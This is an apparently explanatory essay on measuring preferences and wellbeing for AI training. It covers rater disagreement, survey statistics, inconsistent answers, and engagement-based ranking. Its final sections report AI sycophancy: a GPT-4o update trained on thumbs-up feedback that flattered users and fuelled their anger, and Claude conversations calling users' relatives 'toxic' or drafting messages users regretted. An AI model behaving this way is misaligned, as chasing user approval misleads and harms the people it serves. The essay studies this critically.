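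### Labellers who err and labellers who differ

The calculation for OpenAI assumed that every contractor was equally accurate, although some are surely better than others. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each person's accuracy without knowing the correct answers. An analyst starts by treating the majority vote on each item as correct and checks how often each labeller matches it. She then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the labellers who did well, and checks everyone again, repeating this until the results stop changing.

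When there are two possible answers and a labeller is equally likely to err in either direction, the right weight for their vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that they are correct. Suppose one labeller is correct 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time. Their weights are 2.9, 0.4 and 0.4, so the first labeller's answer wins even when both others disagree. A simple majority vote would be correct only 82% of the time. The full method also estimates which mistakes each person tends to make, so it can correct for someone who is too quick to call an answer unsafe.

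Like the simpler calculation, this method assumes that labellers make mistakes independently and that every item has a correct answer. If most labellers share a liking for long answers, the method will give a low weight to anyone who judges by content alone. It will also give a low weight to a person with unusual tastes.

Other models allow for real differences of opinion. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range means that people are likely to disagree about it. These models scored 0.16 higher than standard ones at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, as measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests a similar approach, in which the reward model predicts an average and a standard deviation and learns from the share of people who chose each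 answer.

A developer cannot determine from comparisons alone how wide these ranges should be, because doubling every standard deviation and every difference between the averages leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

Developers could also train a model to score answers separately for each person, given enough judgements from everyone. Separate scores may not have been necessary for OpenAI's contractors. Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups, trained reward models on judgements from four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the groups used for training to 69.6% on the fifth. But a few dozen contractors doing the same job may have more in common than the public does.

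### A thousand answers about life satisfaction

Averaging works differently in a wellbeing survey, because answers vary mainly with how satisfied people actually are with their lives. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen people rate their lives from 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. This is realistic, as *Stability and change in life satisfaction in Japan* reports 2.34 for a 2019 survey that used a scale from 0 to 10. The standard error of the average is 2.2/√1,000, or about 0.07, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 0.14 points either way.

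Detecting a change takes many more people, because the surveys before and after it both contain sampling error. For a change of 0.1 points, the number needed in each survey is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2.2/0.1)² ≈ 7,600

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. A fall of 0.1 matters because it could mean that one person in ten became a full point less satisfied.

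With 1,000 people in each survey, the smallest change researchers could detect this reliably is 0.28 points. The OECD recommends at least 2,000 respondents, which would reduce that to 0.19 points, and ideally 5,000 or more, which would reduce it to 0.12 or less. All these figures assume a simple random sample. If interviewers visit clusters of neighbours and the design effect is 1.9, the required sample rises from 7,600 to about 14,400.

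Interviewing the same people both times requires fewer people, because lasting differences between them cancel out. If their two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.59, about 3,100 people are enough, provided they all take part again.

### How predictable an answer can be

When the aim is to learn about one person, there are far fewer answers to average. Researchers often treat her answer as the sum of her usual level of satisfaction and a random error, which might come from a passing mood or a wish to make a good impression. The correlation between two rounds of answers from the same people is called test-retest reliability. If errors on different occasions are unrelated, it equals the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in people's usual levels.

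*Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* reports a reliability of about 0.67 for single questions that people answered again after an average of 27 days, and 0.80 for a five-question scale. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* cites an average of 0.72 for single questions in four large national studies. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower estimate of 0.59.

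If answers have a reliability of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 2.2 points, their random error has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If Ruth answers 7, her usual level could plausibly be from about 4 to 10. Assuming usual levels and errors both follow bell curves, her answer provides about 0.64 bits of information about her usual level.

Reliability also caps a model's R², the share of the variation in people's answers that its predictions account for. A model that predicted everyone's usual level exactly would still miss the random errors, so its R² would be 0.59. The cap is approximate, because measured reliability will be too high if people remember their earlier answers and repeat them. A model with data on what had happened to Ruth that morning might also predict part of the "random" error and exceed the cap.

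Oparina and colleagues tested how closely machine learning could predict people's answers to life-satisfaction questions, using 2010 to 2018 data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, the UK Household Longitudinal Study and Gallup's daily poll in the United States. They trained each model on 80% of the respondents and tested it on the remaining 20%.

Their baseline was linear regression, which adds up a separate effect for each fact about a person. Gradient boosting, the best of the machine-learning methods, builds a series of decision trees, each built to correct the errors left by the trees before it. It can find patterns that the researcher didn't specify, such as extra income making no difference beyond a certain point. Each method first used standard facts such as age, income, health and marital status, and then nearly everything else in the survey apart from direct questions about wellbeing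 and mental health. That meant 67 variables in the American poll and about 450 in each of the others.

| R² on unseen respondents | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard facts, linear regression | 0.103 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| Standard facts, gradient boosting | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.140 |
| All variables, linear regression | 0.284 | 0.215 | 0.270 |
| All variables, gradient boosting | 0.318 | 0.243 | 0.280 |

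Gradient boosting raised R² by 0.005 to 0.034. Oparina and colleagues note that this is often comparable to what regression gains from adding health variables, so it isn't negligible. In points on the scale, though, the gain is tiny. Predicting the average for everyone gives a typical error of 2.2 points, which is the standard deviation. Regression with all the German variables reduces this to 1.86, and gradient boosting to 1.82. A model at the 0.59 cap would still have a typical error of 1.41.

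Other evidence also suggests the choice of algorithm matters little. *Psychological distress, digital behavioral risks, and physical activity* compares six algorithms on a sample of Arabic-speaking adults. Linear regression and a close variant predicted life satisfaction best, with an R² of 0.129.

More respondents would probably not have helped much either. The American poll had more than three times as many as the German survey had in any year, yet its best R² was lower, perhaps because it recorded fewer facts about each person. Oparina and colleagues conclude that an R² of about 0.3 is the most that current surveys allow. That is roughly half the maximum possible if reliability is 0.59, and closer to two-fifths if it is 0.72.

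Even that 0.3 depends on asking people about their feelings. In Britain, two of the three best predictors of life satisfaction were whether people said they worried a lot and whether they said they felt very relaxed. The researchers counted these as personality traits, so they kept them when they removed the direct wellbeing questions. A system that had only facts such as income and marital status would be closer to the table's first two rows, and even those include people's reports of their own health.

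## Answers that do not reflect a settled preference

Averaging removes errors that scatter evenly around a real value, such as Ruth's usual level of satisfaction. It doesn't help when people have no opinion to report, form one from the wording of the question, or answer a different question from the one the researcher intended. Collecting more of these answers makes the average more precise, but it still doesn't measure what the researcher wanted to know. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should check for such problems before deciding how to combine people's judgements.

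### Answers with no opinion behind them

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions. The political scientist Philip Converse (1964) reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that, on some issues, the answers changed so much between interviews that they looked almost random. He later used the term "non-attitudes" for such answers, which come from people who have no opinion on the matter but reply anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Results can change greatly when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option.

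Suppose 30% of people have an opinion about a policy, and 80% of that group support it. The other 70% guess, splitting evenly between support and opposition. A survey will find 59% support (24% from people with an opinion and 35% from guesses). A larger sample would narrow the margin of error around 59%, but it would not bring the estimate closer to the 80% support among people with an opinion.

But changing answers don't prove that someone is guessing. A person who leans towards a policy and would support it on 70% of days gives the same answer twice only 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used the same interviews to reject the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because real attitudes can produce varying answers. Interviewing each person twice can't settle the dispute without an assumption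 about how much a real opinion varies.

### A bet that people choose but price lower

Other people do have a preference, but they form it while answering, out of whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. The classic demonstration comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, who offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets such as these:

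- **The safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **The long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safe bet pays $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. They rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed them as when they didn't, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

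Lichtenstein and Slovic think that a person pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, so she sets a higher price when she starts from $16 than from $4. Choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so the chances of winning and the possible losses matter more. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. The size of the long shot's prize affected only the prices people set, and the size of its possible loss affected only their choices.

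Playing for real money made the reversals less common but did not eliminate them. When 14 students played for cash, they priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal occurred in only 11% of the cases where they had chosen the long shot, so carelessness is a poor explanation.

In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student preferred a safe bet to a long shot but priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein proposed that the student buy the long shot from her for 550, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that back to her for 401. He accepted each step and ended up with no bet and 149 points fewer. He saw the problem, but still said he would be happier playing the safe bet and that it would be wrong to lower his price for the long shot.

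Asking another thousand students would have measured both conflicting rankings more precisely without resolving the conflict. AI developers face a similar problem because they can ask people to choose between two answers or to score each one separately. If the two formats draw people's attention to different features of the answers, a reward model will partly learn the effects of the format.

### One question, several meanings

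People with firm views can also interpret the same question differently. Asked which of two drafts of a letter is more helpful, one person may pick the more informative draft, another the more comforting one, and a third the one that is easier to act on. Their answers might differ only because they understand "helpful" differently, even though they agree about the merits of both drafts.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged whether a chatbot had responded safely in each of 350 conversations. A language model tagged each conversation with features such as "user asks for advice" or "model changes the subject". The researchers then found a short set of rules that predicted each person's "unsafe" labels and compared it with the rules that predicted experts'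 labels.

Some people labelled conversations unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions could fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which the instructions didn't cover. Age groups also differed. For instance, when a user claimed the Earth was flat, millennials were more likely than older people to object to a kind reply that moved on to Mount Everest.

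Oesterling and colleagues distinguish mistakes about the task, unclear rules and differences in values, because each needs a different remedy. They admit that the last two overlap. For example, a company can't clarify whether changing the subject counts as safe without taking a side in a disagreement about values.

### Testing people's ratings for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted answers into four categories and looked for each category in two datasets. In one of them, PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries scored 68,371 chatbot replies (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants wrote a message, saw replies from up to four AI models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026). The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues,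 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI system for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

A settled preference should stay the same when irrelevant things change. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests: showing people the same item again later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing answers to different items that involve the same value. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" would pass all four, so detecting differences in interpretation requires other methods, such as interviews.

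For an initial count, the researchers used software to find pairs of similar requests rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Both figures are doubtful. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, using 43,933 pairs. That larger pool may include different answers to the same request, which people have good reason to score differently. The PluriHarms figure covers seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers thought one request was worse. By their later classification, people had correctly rated the worse request more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases that the researchers had initially counted as inconsistent.

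The most direct evidence is 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave clearly different scores to identical answers from the same model to the same message. The researchers read and categorized each case.

| Category | Cases | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no opinion to report | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
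| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: confusion or careless reading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

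These counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because the researchers looked only at ratings that had changed. They also judged that nobody could have a stable preference about a reply to "Hello", so they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. But PRISM's participants rated several replies side by side. Someone with a real preference might score a plain greeting lower next to a warmer one, so some of these ratings may have changed because the comparison did.

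Three of the seven pairs in PluriHarms made essentially the same request in different words, so they can be used to test whether wording changes people's ratings. A person's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

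Comparing the averages shows whether such errors cancel out. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22.2% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were nearly equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor requests, 24.2% of people gave ratings that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would not close that gap, because the wording shifted ratings mostly in one direction. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the higher-rated version mentions ignoring alarms, which some people may have reasonably considered worse.

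### Removing inconsistent raters

The details of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper suggest that removing inconsistent raters has smaller effects than those given in the abstract. According to the abstract, removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moves average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. But 13.19 points is the gap between the more consistent half of PluriHarms raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

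The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11 requests. The published figure of 18.6% is probably the two added together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

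The way PluriHarms identified inconsistent people is a more serious problem. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers compared each person's ratings of different requests on the same theme, such as privacy. They divided the variance of those ratings by the variance expected if that person's ratings were grouped at random, and counted a low ratio as consistent.

But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that ranged from harmless to extremely harmful. People gave an average score of 28 to a question about how a school records grades and 51 to one about the personal details it keeps on pupils. A rater who notices this difference gets a higher inconsistency score than one who gives 80 to anything involving privacy. This could also explain why the "consistent" raters saw more harm, since some of them may have reacted to an alarming theme without weighing each request. In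 the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes explained more than four times as much of the variance in the ratio as differences between people. The filter may therefore remove some of the most careful raters along with the careless ones.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested other common filters on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly. The filters often removed genuine raters who disagreed with the majority. Removing fewer than 5% of raters worked best, and removing more moved the average answers away from those of the genuine raters. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer, so a rule that rewards uniform ratings would keep them.

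Researchers also lose information when they treat high agreement as proof of quality. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that they can raise agreement by discarding dissenters. Some dissent has identifiable sources. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of abuse online tended to rate requests as more harmful. But their measures of background and personality explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when considered in combination.

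Repeating some questions would distinguish people who change their minds from people who notice differences. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend offering an "unsure" option. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting answers would produce better reward models.

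### One person's 7 and another's 5

Answers to wellbeing surveys are also hard to interpret. The question about life satisfaction doesn't define how good a life has to be to count as a 7, so Ruth might answer 7 and her colleague Tom 5 even if they are equally satisfied. These differences in how people use the scale would cancel out in comparisons between large groups if they were unrelated to anything else. But if one group tends to give higher numbers for the same level of satisfaction, the error remains however many people take part.

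Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measure how people differ in their use of rating scales by asking calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. They describe each person's scale use with two numbers, one for where that person centres the scale and one for how widely they spread their answers.

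Suppose people rate how dark two grey squares are, and the average ratings are 3 and 8. Ruth rates them 5 and 9. Her ratings are 4 points apart and the average ratings are 5 apart, so her spread is 0.8, and her ratings fit the formula 2.6 + 0.8 × the average rating. Reversing the formula changes her life satisfaction rating from 7 to (7 − 2.6)/0.8, or 5.5. Tom rates the squares 2 and 7, one point below average each time, so his life satisfaction rating of 5 becomes 6, which is higher than Ruth's corrected rating.

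This works only if people use the scale the same way for their lives as for grey squares. Benjamin and colleagues therefore measure both general scale-use habits and habits specific to one aspect of wellbeing. Among about 3,350 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, they found substantial differences in scale use that were related to demographic characteristics. In a review of *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* for The Unjournal, Caspar Kaiser called the method a major innovation but wanted to see it tested on more diverse and reliable samples.

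### Rankings that depend on the scale

Even if everyone used the scale identically, comparing groups would require an assumption about the distances between answers. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this assumption can decide which group comes out happier. Suppose two towns answer a question with three options:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 0, 1, 2 | Average if scored 0, 1, 3 |
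|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 25% | 45% | 30% | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| Town B | 10% | 70% | 20% | 1.10 | 1.30 |

Town B is happier if the two steps between answers are equal, and Town A is happier if the upper step is twice as large. Both scorings keep the answers in the right order, and nothing in the survey favours one over the other.

Economists often assume instead that happiness follows a bell curve within each group, with average μ and standard deviation σ. Bond and Lang's objection applies here too. Replace each person's happiness h with exp(ch), where c is a positive number. Everyone stays in the same order, but differences near the top grow. The group's new average is exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), which depends on its spread as well as its old average. If B has the higher average and A the wider spread, A overtakes B when:

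c > 2(μ_B − μ_A)/(σ_A² − σ_B²)

If the averages are 0.1 apart, and the variance is 1.2 in the group with the lower average and 1.0 in the other, the ranking reverses once c exceeds 1. When c is 1, each one-unit step up the old scale is worth 2.7 times the step below it. A reversal is possible unless the two spreads are exactly equal. If the group with the higher average also has the wider spread, stretching the bottom of the scale can reverse the ranking instead.

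Bond and Lang examined nine areas of happiness research, and none met the conditions for ranking groups by happiness without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. They show that these assumptions affect well-known findings, including whether men have become happier relative to women and whether moving families out of poor neighbourhoods made them happier.

The main reply is that a rescaling may be possible but implausible. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), which traces the debate, cites evidence that people space their answers fairly evenly, but also real results that change direction when the spacing changes. In more recent experiments, people used scales only slightly unevenly. Researchers who allowed for this in over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers found that effects mostly kept their direction but not their relative sizes. A claim that unemployment lowers life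 satisfaction is therefore safer than a claim about how much extra income would make up for unemployment.

### Why the answers are still useful

People have more reason to hold a view about their own lives than about a distant policy. Their answers about life satisfaction are far from random, with estimates of test-retest reliability ranging from 0.59 to 0.80. Part of this stability could come from how people use the scale, because someone who tends to give high numbers would do so every time.

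People who report dissatisfaction with a job or a marriage are more likely to leave it, and scale habits explain this less well. A habit of giving low numbers would not by itself lead anyone to resign, so people who score their jobs low must, on average, differ in some way that affects what they do next.

If someone consistently gives high numbers, their answers can still show change, just as a bathroom scale with a constant error still shows changes in weight. But because Ruth's answers have a narrow spread, a fall from 7 to 6 represents a real fall of 1.25 points. Evidence from a German panel survey suggests that people's answering habits stay fairly stable. Researchers showed participants nine drawings of how satisfaction might change over time and asked which one resembled their own lives. Their choices closely matched the answers they had given over the years, which would be unlikely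 if they had kept changing what they meant by a 7.

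## What people choose, what they approve of and how well they live

A chatbot company can collect a lot of data without asking its users anything. Its software records what a user clicks, when they open the app, how long they stay and whether they come back the next day. These records cost almost nothing to collect. Finding out whether the chatbot has improved the user's life takes surveys, so companies tend to rely on the records instead.

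These measures can diverge widely, as they do for Ruth's colleague Tom. He has quarrelled with his brother, and every night he tells a chatbot about it. The chatbot replies that he is right and his brother is toxic. Tom's behaviour is using the chatbot for forty minutes a night. His immediate approval is the thumbs-up he gives when it agrees with him. His later judgement is what he would say in three months, once he knows how following its advice turned out. His wellbeing is how well his life is going.

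The company has plenty of data on Tom's visits and thumbs-ups, but none on his later judgement or his wellbeing. Its records would look the same whether the chats were helping him through a bad month or keeping him from making peace with his brother. Even with complete data, people could disagree about whether the chats were good for him. A hedonist would count the comfort as a benefit for as long as it lasted, while an objective list theorist could count the loss of his brother as a harm even if Tom stopped missing him.

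### Why watching Tom is not enough

A researcher who watches Tom sees him open the chatbot instead of ringing his brother. To infer what he values, she also has to assume something about how he makes decisions. Suppose that a call would give him an unpleasant evening, worth −1 to him, but bring benefits worth 3 over the following months. The chatbot gives him a pleasant evening, worth 1, and nothing afterwards. If Tom gave the future its full weight, the call would be worth 2 and he would ring. If he counts future benefits at half their value, the call is worth only 0.5 and he opens the chatbot. Other explanations fit his behaviour equally well:

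| What Tom values | How he decides | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot more than his brother | Picks the best option | Opens the chatbot |
| His brother more, in the long run | Counts future benefits at half their value | Opens the chatbot |
| His brother more than the chatbot | Always picks the worst option | Opens the chatbot |
| Nothing at all | Opens the chatbot whatever he values | Opens the chatbot |

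Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including any biases. For any behaviour and any set of goals, some planner would produce that behaviour from those goals, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the goals are. This holds even if the researcher knows what Tom would do in every possible situation, so watching him for longer would not help.

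When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goals and the planner. Such a program also determines what Tom does, so it can't be much shorter than a program that only describes his behaviour. The explanation in which he values nothing is barely longer than that, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so an explanation in which Tom loves his brother is about as simple as one in which he hates his brother and always acts against his own wishes.

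The two researchers also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than these absurd ones. It has to specify how strong each of Tom's biases is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias.

One objection is that people work out one another's goals all the time, and often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they could not have learned from observation alone. They think a few such assumptions might be enough for an AI system to learn the rest from data.

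Reward models already rely on an assumption of this kind. The Bradley-Terry formula treats people's errors as random, so they should choose the better option more often. If Tom makes the same mistake every night, a model built on that formula will record a strong preference for the chatbot. Asking him what he wants also requires an assumption, since what he says is also behaviour. But the assumption that people usually tell the truth about their goals is easier to defend than the assumption that they always act on them.

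### Choosing the better-paid job

Even a careful choice may serve goals other than happiness. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, Cornell University students and a national telephone sample. One was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allowed six. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

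The two answers matched 83% of the time on average, and the mismatches mostly went in one direction. Among the students, 24% gave conflicting answers about the two jobs, and nearly all of those students expected to be happier with more sleep but would have chosen the higher-paying job. When the choice was between following their interests and a more practical career, 38% gave conflicting answers. As a check, the researchers also included a choice between an apple and an orange, where little besides enjoyment was at stake, and only 5% of answers conflicted. These figures leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

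Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in the students' choices. Adding eleven other considerations raised this to 41%. The most important of these were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status. Happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, but people were willing to give up some of it for other things.

Asking each person both questions may have exaggerated the conflict. When different people answered each question, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody checked whether the better-paid job would have made people less happy.

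Benjamin and colleagues found the weakest match between choices and happiness in the situations they had modelled on important decisions in students' lives. That is a reason for caution if a company wants to treat choices as a measure of happiness, even with a match of 83%. Tom's habit also differs from the choices in the study, because he opens the chatbot without comparing it with anything.

### Ranking by engagement

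Most large social media platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of ranking with what 806 Twitter users said they wanted. In February 2023, software collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

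Twitter's own experiments had shown that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But readers liked the tweets it chose only slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and left readers with a worse opinion of those opponents.

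Milli and colleagues then simulated a ranking based on what users said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's selection. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. What people say they want may therefore be good for their mood but bad for their understanding of their opponents. The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per person, so a ranking that chose from millions could turn out differently.

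Each user judged tweets from both sources, so differences between people can't explain these results. The design gives good evidence that the algorithm selected angrier tweets. But it can't show whether reading them for months changes anyone's attitudes or wellbeing, because the researchers recorded reactions to single tweets in one sitting.

### Small surveys that score every post

Platforms also ask a small random sample of users questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" They train a model on the answers to predict how other users would answer for each post, and use the predictions alongside engagement to rank posts. A few thousand answers can influence billions of rankings, much as a reward model extends the judgements of a few dozen contractors.

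*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises what staff from seven major platforms reported at a workshop. Five platforms already used surveys in this way. One said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Some platforms also found that a model worked better for some subjects or users than for others.

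Survey wording also causes problems. When asked whether a post was worth their time, most people rate it 4 or 5 out of 5, because that is an easy standard to meet. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly enthusiastic options, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

Short-term engagement can even be a poor guide to long-term engagement. When YouTube showed fewer tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered after three months. In a longer test, Facebook applied fewer checks on clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

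Improving people's lives measurably is harder. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to content ranking usually shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on a typical life-satisfaction scale. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with others by 2% but had no effect on general wellbeing.

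The best-documented attempt to rank posts for wellbeing began at Facebook in late 2017. According to Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, the company asked a panel of thousands of people which content they found most meaningful. It trained a model to predict "meaningful interactions" and ranked posts higher if they were likely to produce them. Facebook treated these interactions as a proxy for wellbeing because research had linked active use of social media to wellbeing and passive scrolling to envy. Related changes to its video product cut time spent on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day.

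In a post on the Partnership on AI blog that gives a personal view, the author criticised Facebook for not publishing an evaluation of how the changes affected wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal document that contains such an evaluation. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could reliably have detected a difference as small as 0.04 points on the life-satisfaction scale. The proxy seems to have changed how people used Facebook but not how they felt about their lives.

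But an experiment on individual users can miss effects on society. If angry posts rank higher, publishers and politicians may write angrier posts, which reach people in both groups. A small average effect can also hide larger effects on a few people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed is full of diet videos.

### The GPT-4o update

Training a chatbot on its users' approval can make it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained this way and was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

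ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, including ones for accuracy, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had reason to expect this to help, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

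The tests before release did not catch the problem. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The results suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no formal test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

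Such a comparison can show that an update causes people to give more thumbs-ups, but not that the update is good for them, however many people take part. OpenAI also did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes, so its explanation remains an informed judgement. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would mean collecting people's later judgements as well as their clicks.

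### Which conversations people rate highly

Tom's nightly chats resemble some that Anthropic found in its own data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that a user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it make personal decisions. They call these risks "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't see whether any harm had followed.

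Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. In some, Claude declared a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story. In others, it wrote full messages that the user apparently sent.

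The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For each of the three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Conversations in which people appeared to have adopted a false belief also scored above average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words against their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. Some who had sent messages drafted by Claude told it "it wasn't me". Thumbs ratings can therefore reflect a harm that the user has noticed, but people who have come to believe something false may keep approving of the conversation that misled them.

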